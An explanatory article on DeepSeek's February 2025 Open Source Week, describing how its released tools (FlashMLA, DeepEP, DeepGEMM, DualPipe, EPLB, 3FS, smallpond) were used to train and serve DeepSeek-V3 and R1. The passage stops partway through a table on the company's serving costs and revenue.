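# DeepSeek's Open Source Week and what it revealed about how frontier models are trained

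## What did DeepSeek release, and what hardware was it built for?

During Open Source Week, a series of releases between 24 February and 1 March 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published much of the software it uses to train its large language models and run them for users. The software is for two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. V3 is a general-purpose model that the company described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024. R1 followed in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made it by training the base version of V3 further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, until the model worked through a problem at length before answering. R1 therefore has the same structure as V3, and the same tools run both.

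DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was 20 months old at the time. It grew out of a quantitative hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and had disclosed no outside investors. It had already made V3 and R1 available for anyone to download. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek promises to share even more AI code in a rare step* (2025) called the plan to publish the code behind them unusual compared with rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep both models and code private.

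### The releases, day by day

On Friday 21 February DeepSeek announced on the social network X that it would publish five code repositories the following week, one a day. The first came out on Monday 24 February, as TechNode reported that day, and Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) treated the fifth, on Friday, as the end. A sixth item, which the announcement had not promised, followed on Saturday. The index that DeepSeek (2025) keeps of the week lists these releases:

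| Date | Release | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | FlashMLA | Computes attention, the step that relates each word to earlier ones, while a model writes its answer |
| 25 February | DeepEP | Moves data between GPUs that hold different parts of a model |
| 26 February | DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices in a fast 8-bit number format |
| 27 February | DualPipe | Schedules training so that GPUs compute while data is in transit |
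| 27 February | EPLB | Spreads the load evenly over GPUs |
| 27 February | Profiling data | Timing records of computation and data transfer |
| 28 February | 3FS | Stores files across many servers and reads them at high speed |
| 28 February | smallpond | Processes large datasets on top of 3FS |
| 1 March | Serving-system overview | Describes how DeepSeek runs V3 and R1, with usage and cost figures |

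Some of these tools are used only for training, some only for running trained models (inference), and some for both. DualPipe is a training schedule, while FlashMLA handles only text generation, according to Li (2025). DeepEP and DeepGEMM are used for both training and inference, as is 3FS, which DeepSeek describes on its GitHub page as a file system for "AI training and inference workloads."

DeepGEMM and smallpond carry the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entries *DeepGEMM* and *smallpond*. DeepSeek's *DeepEP* has the same licence, except for the code that refers to NVSHMEM, an Nvidia communication library with its own terms. The index is under CC0, a waiver of copyright, according to Star History's *deepseek-ai/open-infra-index*.

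The index contains no training data, although BNN Bloomberg had understood that the plan included the data behind the models. It also omits HAI-LLM, the in-house framework that ran V3's training, so DeepSeek released a set of components rather than a complete training system. The DeepEP documentation says the published code may differ slightly from what the V3 report describes.

DeepSeek, which called itself a "tiny team", explained the release by writing that "every line shared becomes collective momentum that accelerates the journey". Liang had given more concrete reasons in a July 2024 interview, which Mo, Baptista and Goh (2025) quote in *DeepSeek to share some AI model code, doubling down on open source*. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", said that contributing to it earned the company respect, and saw it as a source of soft power. These are the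 company's own accounts, and openness had also served its interests. Shen, in *AI start-up DeepSeek to open-source 5 code repositories next week*, called the free availability of V3 and R1 critical to the company's rise.

The week was also less of a break with the past than press coverage suggested. Six months earlier, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) had described DeepSeek's previous cluster in detail. The cluster used 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs of the cheaper kind that plugs into an ordinary server slot, with about 83% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's own A100 servers at 60% of the price. The paper also covers 3FS and mentions that HAI Platform, the software that assigns jobs to the cluster, was already open source.

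### One token in one layer

Most of the released tools deal with processing a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a single layer of V3. V3 represents each token as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, and passes it through 61 layers in turn. Each layer changes the vector in a way that depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

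A layer begins with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes keys, which help determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values, which hold the information later tokens take from it. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so a server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Long texts make this cache very large, so DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) to shrink it. For each token and layer, MLA stores one short compressed vector and a small key that marks the token's position, then recovers the full keys and values from these. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's cache at about 70 kilobytes per token over all layers, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. V3's figure works out to 576 stored numbers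 per token in each layer.

The cache is also why serving has two phases. Prefill reads the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. Decode then generates the answer token by token. Each new token requires reading the cache again, so memory speed tends to limit decode more than arithmetic does.

After attention the token reaches the experts. V3 is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model whose layers contain many sub-networks, or experts, of which each token uses only a few. An MoE layer in V3 has 256 routed experts, from which the model picks 8 for each token, and one shared expert that every token uses. To pick the eight, the layer compares the token's vector u with a vector eᵢ that represents expert i, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

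sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The eight experts with the highest scores win, after a small correction that keeps all experts about equally busy. The layer divides each winning score by the sum of the eight, which gives the weights g₁ to g₈, and adds everything up:

output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

Here S is the shared expert and E₁ to E₈ are the experts chosen for this token. The other 248 are not used. Each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and training takes about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion by Zhao and colleagues' count.

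The saving in arithmetic comes with heavy traffic between GPUs, because no single GPU could hold all the experts. DeepSeek used expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. During training it spread the 256 experts of a layer over 64 GPUs in 8 nodes (a node is one server, here with eight GPUs), so each GPU held four. A token's eight experts are therefore mostly on other machines. Sending the token to them is called dispatch, and gathering their results is called combine. DeepSeek dispatches in FP8, which uses 8 bits per number, and combines in BF16, which uses 16. FP8 is faster and smaller but less precise. For each chosen expert, about 7 kilobytes go out and 14 come back. Training adds a backward pass, in which the system works out how each parameter should change. In this pass a combine reverses each dispatch and a dispatch reverses each combine, so a token makes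 four transfers per MoE layer.

The next layer may sit on another GPU. V3's training used pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers across GPUs that work in sequence. The pipeline had 16 positions, so each held 128 of the 2,048 GPUs, enough for two groups of 64. The drawback of a pipeline is that GPUs spend time waiting for their turn, which is called the bubble. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of bubble in a 20-second training step.

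Each GPU runs the work as kernels, programs that each do one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Kernels run on the GPU's many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). In training, SMs must also handle the dispatch and combine traffic, and an SM cannot compute while it moves data. DeepSeek set aside 20 SMs per GPU for this traffic.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation. Time spent waiting and moving data lowers it. Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 43.7% for V3's training, or 38.9% excluding the half of the attention arithmetic that the model does not need. They measure against the BF16 peak, but V3 does most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, which can run twice as fast, so the share would be lower against the FP8 peak.

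### The cluster and its slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs in 256 nodes. Nvidia made the H800 to satisfy US export rules. It is a version of the H100, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2023, with slower links between GPUs. GPUs within a node exchange data over NVLink, whose total bandwidth Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s). That is 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is usable. Nvidia also slowed the chip's double-precision arithmetic, but this matters far more to scientific simulation than to language models.

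Between nodes, data travels over InfiniBand, a slower network. DeepSeek put eight InfiniBand cards in every node, one for each GPU, partly to make up for the weakened NVLink. Each card carries 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice with small messages. (The V3 report compares 160 with 50 and calls NVLink 3.2 times as fast; Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of figure for both and get 4.) In the Fire-Flyer cluster, eight GPUs had shared one card of half the speed, so each node in the new cluster has 16 times the network capacity. An and colleagues had proposed the change in 2024, specifically for MoE training.

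Even so, the network was barely enough. In the training setup for which DeepSeek reports DeepEP's speed, each GPU handles 4,096 tokens at a time. If the eight experts of every token sat on eight other nodes, dispatch and combine would together push about 700 megabytes through each InfiniBand card for every layer of the forward pass:

4,096 tokens × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × (1 + 2) bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 14 milliseconds

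The computation takes less time. Roughly a third of the 250 billion operations per token are in the forward pass, which works out to about 5.6 trillion operations in each of the 61 layers for the 4,096 tokens. An H800 running at its BF16 peak would need about 6 milliseconds per layer, and less where it can use FP8. This is a rough estimate, since no GPU reaches its peak. V3 avoids the worst case by sending each token to at most four nodes, which cuts the transfer time to about 7 milliseconds.

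That is close to what DeepSeek reports. The V3 report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so a GPU that did the two in turn would spend about half its time waiting for data. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026), which presents a system for programming large training runs, uses this figure to argue that MoE training needs fine control over what each GPU does and when.

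The links between GPUs also limit how fast the model can serve users. Zhao and colleagues consider a system where every GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Over InfiniBand, sending tokens to the experts and returning the results would take 121 microseconds per layer, so no user could receive more than 67 tokens per second even if computation took no time. With Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s in each direction, the same transfers would take under 7 microseconds and the limit would rise to about 1,200 tokens per second. In this calculation the difference comes only from the links, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the second figure.

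Export rules may have limited the size of the cluster as well as the speed of its links. DeepSeek divided its InfiniBand network into eight separate planes, one for each GPU in a node. This design in theory supports 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not name the constraints, but US export controls are the obvious reading, since the same paper attributes the H800's slower NVLink to "regulatory compliance". The figure covers only this network, not any GPUs that DeepSeek owned or rented elsewhere.

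## How was V3 trained on 2,048 GPUs, and which methods were new?

V3's training relied on three methods whose code DeepSeek published during Open Source Week. FP8 training, for which DeepSeek released the DeepGEMM code, speeds up the arithmetic. DeepEP reduces the traffic between nodes, and DualPipe lets GPUs compute while the remaining traffic is in transit. All three combine earlier work with DeepSeek's own additions.

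### FP8 training and DeepGEMM

FP8 gains speed by giving up precision. V3 uses a variant called E4M3, with one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. The largest number it can hold is 448, the smallest positive number is about 0.002, and rounding can change a number by about 6%.

Software fits a set of numbers into this range by dividing them all by a scaling factor, usually the largest absolute value in the set divided by 448, and multiplying the factor back in later. The standard practice was to use one factor for a whole matrix, which works badly if the matrix contains an outlier. If the largest value is 1,000, the factor is about 2.2, so a value of 0.001 becomes about 0.00045 and rounds to zero.

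DeepSeek solved this by using many more factors, as described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Activations, the vectors that pass through the model, get one factor per 1×128 tile, which is 128 neighbouring numbers of one token, so a 7,168-number vector has 56 factors. Weights, the parameters in the matrices, get one factor per 128×128 block. An outlier in an activation now affects only the 127 other numbers in its tile. In a tile whose largest value is 0.005, a value of 0.001 comes out as 0.00098.

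This changes the multiplication itself. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, which now breaks into groups of 128 products with their own factors:

entry = Σ over groups (activation factor × weight factor × sum of the group's 128 products)

The second problem was a loss of precision in the long sums. Tensor cores, the parts of an SM that multiply matrices, keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they work in FP8 on an H800. FP32, the 32-bit format that programmers normally want for such totals, keeps 24. DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, where each entry of the result was a sum of 4,096 products, and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2%.

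DeepSeek therefore moves the partial sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products. The SM's ordinary arithmetic units multiply it by the two scaling factors and add it to a total in FP32. The factors also change every 128 numbers, so the scaling and the FP32 addition need only one interruption. Two groups of threads take turns, one multiplying while the other moves its sums. According to DeepSeek, 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without slowing the GPU much.

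DeepSeek kept some parts of the model in higher precision, including attention, normalization and the step that picks the experts. It also kept the master copy of the weights in FP32, since each training step changes them by very small amounts.

DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens; the other had about 230 billion and was trained on 0.9 trillion. The FP8 models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 models' loss. This is good evidence for models of those sizes, but DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison on V3 itself. Zhao and colleagues explain that exhaustive tests at full scale cost too much.

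In another trial, DeepSeek used 128×128 blocks for the gradients of the activations, which would have simplified the backward pass, but training of a 16-billion-parameter model diverged. DeepSeek hypothesizes that these gradients vary too much from token to token for tokens to share a scaling factor.

DeepSeek claims to have been the first to demonstrate FP8 training on an extremely large model. Zhao and colleagues make the narrower claim that no open-source large model had used FP8 training before, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. The narrower claim is safer, since a closed laboratory could have done the same without telling anyone. Parts of the method also had precedents. The V3 report credits earlier work for the move to FP32 and compares the small groups to "microscaling" formats, which researchers had proposed in 2023 and Nvidia built into its next generation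 of GPUs, Blackwell.

DeepGEMM does the multiplication in one core kernel of about 300 lines. In DeepSeek's tests on an H800, reported in DeepGEMM's original documentation, it reached 1,358 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), a little over two thirds of the chip's FP8 peak. An engineer who benchmarked Nvidia's cuBLAS library on an H200, a GPU with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, got a peak of about 1,350 TFLOPS. The two tests used different matrices, but they suggest that DeepGEMM roughly matches cuBLAS's speed while also doing the extra scaling work.

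DeepSeek's published speed-ups compare DeepGEMM with the company's own earlier code, which was built on Nvidia's CUTLASS library. For matrices with 64 rows, the kind that decoding produces, DeepGEMM was 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast. With 4,096 rows, which is closer to training, it was 0% to 20% faster. At release, DeepGEMM did not cover a whole training step because it lacked the kernels for weight gradients, which DeepSeek added in May 2025.

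Much of the gain on small matrices comes from compiling each kernel when the program runs, once the matrix sizes are known. The kernel can also divide its output into blocks of unusual sizes to keep more of the GPU's 132 SMs busy. For example, a 256×7,168 output divides into 112 blocks of the usual 128×128 size, which leaves 20 SMs idle. Using 128×112 blocks instead produces 128 blocks and leaves only four SMs idle.

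The optimization that drew the most attention was an edit to compiled machine code. DeepSeek found that a CUTLASS FP8 kernel ran faster when compiled with version 12.3 of Nvidia's compiler than with 12.2. Nvidia does not fully document its machine code, so DeepSeek compared the two outputs and found one bit that differed in an alternating pattern across a series of addition instructions. Open-source decodings of the instruction set indicated that this bit controls whether a group of threads yields to another. DeepSeek then wrote a script that edits the compiled program, setting the bit in a similar pattern for the instructions that scale and add the partial sums. This made some multiplications more than 10% faster, though DeepSeek called its explanation for the speedup "just a guess".

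Engineers who discussed the release online disagreed about how remarkable this was. Some were astonished that anyone would work at this level. Others replied that people do this when performance matters enough, and one pointed out that Scott Gray had done the same and more in 2015 for an older generation of Nvidia GPUs. Another said a three-person team at a former employer had decoded most of a later generation's instructions for the same purpose but, as far as the commenter knew, had not published the resulting kernels. By these accounts, specialists already knew the technique, and the unusual part was releasing it in working code under a permissive licence.

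By July 2025, version 12.9 of Nvidia's compiler arranged the instructions this way automatically, and DeepSeek removed its own step, according to DeepGEMM's later documentation. DeepGEMM had meanwhile reached 1,550 TFLOPS on the H800 through other improvements.

### DeepEP

Faster arithmetic makes the network problem worse, since GPUs finish sooner and then wait for data. DeepEP, the library for dispatch and combine, reduces the number of times a token must cross the slow network. Take a token on GPU 3 of one node, whose eight experts sit on four other nodes, two on each. If the GPU sent a copy to each expert separately, the token would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepEP needs four crossings:

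1. The GPUs first tell each other how many tokens they will send, so that each can reserve the right amount of memory.
2. GPU 3 sends one copy of the token over InfiniBand to GPU 3 of each of the four nodes.
3. Each of these GPUs forwards the token over NVLink to the GPUs in its node that hold the chosen experts.
4. After the experts have run, their results return over NVLink to GPU 3 of the same node, which adds them up.
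5. One sum per node crosses InfiniBand back to the first GPU, and that GPU adds the four sums.

Forwarding alone does not limit a token to four crossings, because its experts could sit on all eight nodes of the group. DeepSeek therefore also restricted how the model chooses experts. For each token, the layer adds up the two highest expert scores on each node, keeps the four nodes with the highest sums, and picks the eight experts from those nodes. If V3 chose its experts at random without this limit, they would fall on about 5.3 of the eight nodes on average. By this estimate, forwarding accounts for most of the saving, while the limit accounts for the rest and ensures that no token needs more than four crossings.

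The limit sometimes prevents a token from using one of its eight highest-scoring experts. Zhao and colleagues list the routing rule among the techniques whose effect on accuracy DeepSeek tested, but they give a figure only for FP8.

DeepSeek chose the four-node limit to suit the hardware. By the V3 report's figures, NVLink can deliver about 3.2 copies of a token within a node in the time one copy takes to reach that node. A token sent to four nodes could therefore use about 13 experts in the same communication time. V3 uses eight, which leaves some room for a larger model.

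The GPU's processing units (SMs) do this forwarding and adding, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 SMs, or 15%, for it. Some of their threads send data over InfiniBand, others forward it from InfiniBand to NVLink, and others receive it. The software shifts threads between these jobs as the load changes. DeepSeek wrote parts of this software in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, so that the transfers would use less of the cache that computing kernels also need.

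DeepEP uses one PTX instruction in a way that Nvidia doesn't guarantee will work. The instruction is meant for reading data that never changes, but DeepEP uses it to read data that other GPUs may still be changing, because this is much faster. DeepSeek tested this on GPUs of the H800's generation and found the results correct. It calls the usage "undefined-behavior" in the documentation and provides a switch to turn it off on other hardware.

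DeepSeek measured 51 GB/s for dispatch and 50 GB/s for combine on 64 GPUs with V3's training settings. The InfiniBand card's maximum is about 50 GB/s, which a measurement can exceed if it counts data that never leaves the node. This left little room for more speed on this network with 64 GPUs, though in April 2025 the Chinese company Tencent contributed changes that improved performance by up to 30%.

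By August 2026 DeepSeek had rewritten DeepEP on top of NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, using a new interface that lets GPU programs start network transfers directly. For training like V3's, the new version needs 4 to 6 SMs, down from 24 in the first published version, and DeepSeek reports equal or better speed. In the V3 report, DeepSeek had asked chip makers for a separate processor to take this work off the SMs. The rewrite achieves much of the same benefit in software on the same generation of GPUs, so part of the original SM use was due to the software rather than the chip.

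DeepEP has had the clearest influence of the three tools. *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, an August 2026 explainer by an engineer at Doubleword, credits it with setting "the modern shape of these kernels". The explainer also describes UCCL, which reimplements DeepEP's operations for AMD's GPUs and for other network cards, including Amazon's. The developers of SGLang, an open-source system for running models, had fully adopted DeepEP and DeepGEMM by May 2025, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). vLLM, a rival system, supports DeepEP alongside kernels from Perplexity and a method based on NCCL.

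Expert parallelism existed years before V3, and NCCL could already route traffic between nodes through NVLink. DeepSeek's contribution was designing the model's routing rule, the traffic forwarding and the network together, and publishing an implementation good enough for others to copy.

### DualPipe

Even with four crossings instead of eight, communication took about as long as computation in V3's training. The steps for one token cannot overlap, because the result of attention must reach the experts before they can start. To stay busy during the transfer, a GPU needs other tokens to work on.

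DualPipe overlaps data transfers with computation by pairing a forward pass with a backward pass. Training divides each batch into micro-batches, and the work that one pipeline stage does on one micro-batch is called a chunk. DualPipe splits a forward chunk into attention, dispatch, experts and combine, does the same with a backward chunk from another micro-batch, and interleaves the two. While the GPU sends tokens for the forward chunk, it computes gradients for the backward chunk, and vice versa. DeepSeek manually adjusted how many of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors handle communication and how many handle computation, and reports that the transfers can then happen entirely while the GPU is computing.

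DualPipe is named for the second part of its method, which feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends at once. Each GPU therefore holds one stage from the front half of the model and one from the back half. Compared with an ordinary pipeline, this reduces the time GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of a training step and empties at the end, but it requires two copies of the parameters.

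DeepSeek's *DualPipe* (2025), the documentation published with the code, compares its bubble with those of two earlier schedules. PP is the number of pipeline stages, F is the time of a forward chunk, B is the time of a full backward chunk, W is the part of B spent computing gradients for the weights, and F&B is the time of a forward and a backward chunk run overlapped. The last two columns use F = 1, B = 2 and W = 1, first if overlapping saves no time (F&B = 3) and then if it saves a third (F&B = 2).

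| Schedule | Bubble | For 16 stages | F&B = 3 | F&B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 15(F + B) | 45 | 45 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 15 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 7(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 7 |

In the conventional schedule, 1F1B, each GPU alternates between one forward and one backward chunk. DualPipe has a far smaller bubble (the time GPUs sit idle) than 1F1B, but so does ZB1P, a "zero-bubble" schedule. DualPipe would barely beat ZB1P if overlapping communication with computation saved no time, so its advantage depends on that overlap. The overlap matters a great deal for a model like V3 and much less for one without experts spread over many nodes.

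Zhao and colleagues measured a bubble of 2.06 seconds in a 19.926-second step, or 10.3%. GPUs ran overlapped pairs for 13.95 seconds, or 70% of the step. Most of the remaining time went to unpaired forward and backward work at the start and end of the step. These measurements come from a comparison of two network layouts that used the same schedule, so they don't show how much waiting DualPipe had removed.

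DualPipe draws heavily on earlier schedules, as DeepSeek acknowledges. The V3 report credits ZeroBubble for splitting the backward pass in two. The previous stage needs only the gradients of its outputs, so a GPU can postpone computing the gradients of the weights and use that work to fill gaps in the schedule, known as the bubble. Sea AI Lab's *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* calls this split the key to removing the bubble. DeepSeek also cites Chimera, a 2021 method that runs a pipeline from both ends. Chimera requires the number of micro-batches to be a multiple of the number of stages, a condition that DualPipe relaxes. DeepSeek's own contribution is mainly the fine-grained pairing that hides expert traffic.

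The same laboratory, the research arm of the Singapore company Sea, objected to the other half of the design on 27 February 2025, the day DeepSeek released the code. In *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) argued that the second copy of the parameters is unnecessary. They observed that the two halves of the pipeline mirror each other. In a pipeline of eight GPUs, the first and last hold the same two stages and follow the same schedule, as do the second and seventh, and so on.

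They fix this by keeping only one half. A micro-batch then follows a V-shaped path, going down through the GPUs for the first half of the model and back up through them for the second. To use all eight GPUs again, the model is split into twice as many stages, each with half as many layers. Every GPU then holds half the parameters that DualPipe requires.

The drawbacks are small. By Qi and colleagues' formula, the factor that multiplies the bubble for 16 GPUs rises from 7 to 7.5. Traffic between stages doubles, but it is small compared with the traffic between experts. Qi and colleagues also showed that a model without expert parallelism could drop the pairing and reach their earlier ZB-V schedule, which has no bubble under ideal conditions. Some of DualPipe's waiting time therefore comes from the pairing it uses to hide communication.

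Before this objection was raised, DeepSeek had argued in the V3 report that the second copy does not add much memory, because the experts are spread over 64 GPUs and each GPU holds only four per layer. The arrangement also puts the first and last layers on the same GPU, where they can share parameters that both need, but the V-shaped schedule does this too. DeepSeek still had to save memory to avoid splitting individual matrices between GPUs, which would have strained the weakened NVLink. It recomputed some intermediate results in the backward pass instead of storing them, and moved a running average of the parameters to the CPU's memory.

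DeepSeek eventually accepted the point. It added the V-shaped schedule to its repository as DualPipeV, as Qi and colleagues note in an update to their post. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training neural networks, also includes this corrected version, which its documentation, *Pipeline Parallelism* (2025), describes as a "more efficient schedule variant".

The released code covers only part of the method. It determines the order of the chunks, but users must write the function that interleaves a forward and a backward chunk for their own model, and this interleaving hides the communication. Interleaving the chunks was still difficult more than a year later. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Washington wrote that general-purpose frameworks such as Megatron, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan did not expose the low-level scheduling choices involved, so trying alternatives often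 meant invasive changes to the framework.

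## How does DeepSeek serve its models, and could others match its figures?

DeepSeek serves V3 and R1 with many of the tools it used for training. But serving has no backward pass to run while data is in transit. Users are also waiting for each word, and every open request needs its own KV cache.

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the overview that ended Open Source Week, explains how the company arranges its GPUs for this. Prefill and decode run on separate groups because each new prompt would interrupt the answers in progress if they shared GPUs. A prefill group has 4 nodes (32 GPUs) and a decode group has 18 (144 GPUs). Each GPU runs attention for its own requests, while the experts are spread across the whole group. To avoid waiting for transfers between GPUs, a group splits its requests in half and computes one half while the other half's tokens are being transferred.

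The decode group is large because each token goes to only 8 of 256 experts, so an expert receives one in 32 tokens on average. A GPU must read an expert's parameters from memory whether the expert processes five tokens or 500. With 128 requests per GPU, each expert would receive an average of 64 tokens per step in a group of 16 GPUs, and 576 in a group of 144. Each GPU in the larger group also has far fewer experts to read.

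### FlashMLA and the KV cache

How many requests fit on a GPU depends on the size of the KV cache. The 576 numbers that V3 stores per token and layer are a compressed vector of 512 and a position key of 64. Over all layers, in BF16, they take up:

576 numbers × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and stores eight keys and eight values in each, all of 128 numbers:

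2,048 numbers × 2 bytes × 126 layers = 516,096 bytes per token

Both results match Zhao and colleagues' totals. With 128 requests of 4,096 tokens each, V3's cache takes about 37 GB of an H800's 80 GB of memory, while Llama's would take 271 GB.

The FlashMLA kernel reads this cache during decode. Li reported that it reached up to 3,000 GB/s on an H800 when limited by memory bandwidth, and 580 TFLOPS when limited by compute. Those figures are about 90% of the chip's memory bandwidth and 59% of its BF16 peak. A new version in April 2025 raised the compute figure to 660 TFLOPS.

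The arithmetic figure matters more for MLA than for most kinds of attention. V3's 128 attention heads each compare tokens in a different way, but all use the same compressed vector, so the GPU does about 240 operations for every byte of cache it reads. Reading the cache at 3,000 GB/s would require about 725 TFLOPS, more than either version of the kernel reached. Arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth therefore limits V3's attention when a GPU handles many long requests.

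Li credits FlashAttention 2 and 3 and Nvidia's CUTLASS library as inspiration for FlashMLA. FlashAttention processes keys and values in blocks that fit in an SM's fast memory, which avoids writing the full table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory. FlashMLA applies this approach to MLA, which DeepSeek had introduced with V2, so it is more a skilled adaptation than a new method. It was still useful to others, and Li later listed versions for AMD's GPUs and for chips from five Chinese companies, including MetaX and Moore Threads. In September 2025 DeepSeek added kernels for its V3.2 model, which reads only selected earlier tokens. These kernels can also use a cache stored mostly in FP8, which takes 656 bytes per token per layer instead of 1,152.

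### EPLB

Some experts are much busier than others, and every GPU in a group has to wait for the one with the most work. EPLB, the expert-parallel load balancer, takes statistics on how often the model uses each expert, makes extra copies of the busiest experts, and places them on GPUs with rarely used ones.

Suppose three GPUs have room for two experts each, and five experts receive 600, 200, 200, 100 and 100 tokens. If each expert has only one copy, one GPU must process at least 600 tokens. With a second copy of the busiest expert, every GPU can process 400. Two of the GPUs each hold one copy, which takes 300 tokens, and one of the 100-token experts, while the third GPU holds the two 200-token experts.

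DeepSeek adds 32 copies to the 256 routed experts in each layer, for a total of 288. This total matches its description of both groups, in which 32 prefill GPUs hold nine routed experts each and 144 decode GPUs hold two each. The copies also make the 144-GPU group possible, since 256 experts would not divide evenly across it.

In tests published by LMSYS, the SGLang developers found that EPLB made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast. The test conditions were favourable because EPLB's statistics came from the same kind of text as the test. On a live service, the popular experts change with what users ask, so an operator has to update the arrangement. EPLB also does not address requests of uneven length. DeepSeek handles those with separate balancers that spread input tokens and KV cache over the GPUs.

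### 3FS and smallpond

A cache in GPU memory helps only while a request is open. When a user sends another message in the same conversation, the server needs the keys and values of the earlier text again. DeepSeek stores them in 3FS, its distributed file system, on solid-state drives (SSDs), which are cheaper than ordinary memory.

DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer File System*, the documentation for 3FS, gives a peak of 40 GiB/s for reading cached data on one node, or about 610,000 tokens per second at 70,272 bytes per token. DeepSeek's prefill nodes averaged about 32,000 newly computed tokens per second, so reading a token's cache can be about 19 times as fast as recomputing it. This is partly because the cache is small. With a cache the size of Llama's, the same connection would deliver about 83,000 tokens per second.

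3FS pools the drives of many storage servers and presents them as one file system. It keeps several copies of each piece of data. A write must reach all of them, but a read can use any one, which spreads the reading over more drives. Keeping these copies reduces the usable space. Glenn Lockwood, a storage specialist, noted that the drives in DeepSeek's earlier cluster had a total capacity of 44 petabytes but provided only a little over 20 pebibytes of usable space. Programs can use 3FS like an ordinary folder, or go through a faster interface that avoids some copying of data in memory.

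In training, 3FS lets GPUs read examples in random order, so nobody has to shuffle the dataset beforehand. It also stores checkpoints, saved states from which a run can restart after a failure. DeepSeek typically saved one every five minutes on the earlier cluster. Lockwood considered losing up to five minutes of work acceptable with 10,000 GPUs but wrote that the approach would not work at larger scales.

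DeepSeek measured a total read speed of 6.6 TiB/s as more than 500 nodes read from 180 storage nodes, with training jobs running in the background. Each storage node had two 25 GB/s network cards, so the test used about 80% of their combined capacity. This is a good result, but it took a lot of fast hardware.

Engineers did not find the basic design of 3FS new. Lockwood compared parts of it to the commercial systems WEKA and VAST. In the forum discussion *An intro to DeepSeek's distributed file system*, jamesblonde compared it to Google's Colossus and Meta's Tectonic, which also keep information about files in a distributed database. The commenter thought the important features were the ordinary folder interface and the support for fast SSDs.

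Smallpond, the data-processing tool that runs on 3FS, met with more doubt. It splits a large job among many machines, each of which normally runs DuckDB, an existing database engine for single computers. In DeepSeek's test, it sorted 110.5 TiB of data in 30 minutes and 14 seconds, using 50 compute nodes and 25 storage nodes.

Sidhu and Chia (2025), in *DeepSeek smallpond, 3FS and data processing for AI*, called the design an implementation of MapReduce, Google's method from the early 2000s. They also noted that Apache Spark, a widely used data engine, sorted 100 terabytes in 23 minutes in 2014. Spark was only about 8% faster per terabyte than smallpond, but it ran on rented cloud machines with ordinary networking and, by their estimate, less than half as many processors. One likely reason for the difference is that smallpond sends its intermediate data through 3FS, while MapReduce could write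 it to each machine's own disk.

Sidhu and Chia sell a competing engine, Daft, but their comparison rests on published results. They also praised 3FS for random reads, which training and KV caches need but sorting does not. They advised that 3FS could suit AI laboratories and trading firms that already own such hardware, and that smallpond was worth considering only for those who already run 3FS. Ritchie, in *Understanding smallpond and 3FS*, likewise thought wide use in analytics unlikely soon.

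### The 545% profit

DeepSeek's usage figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. On average, V3 and R1 occupied 226.75 nodes. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

It then calculated what the day's tokens would have earned if every one had been sold at R1's prices.

| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Revenue |
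|---|---|---|---|
| Input, found in the disk cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
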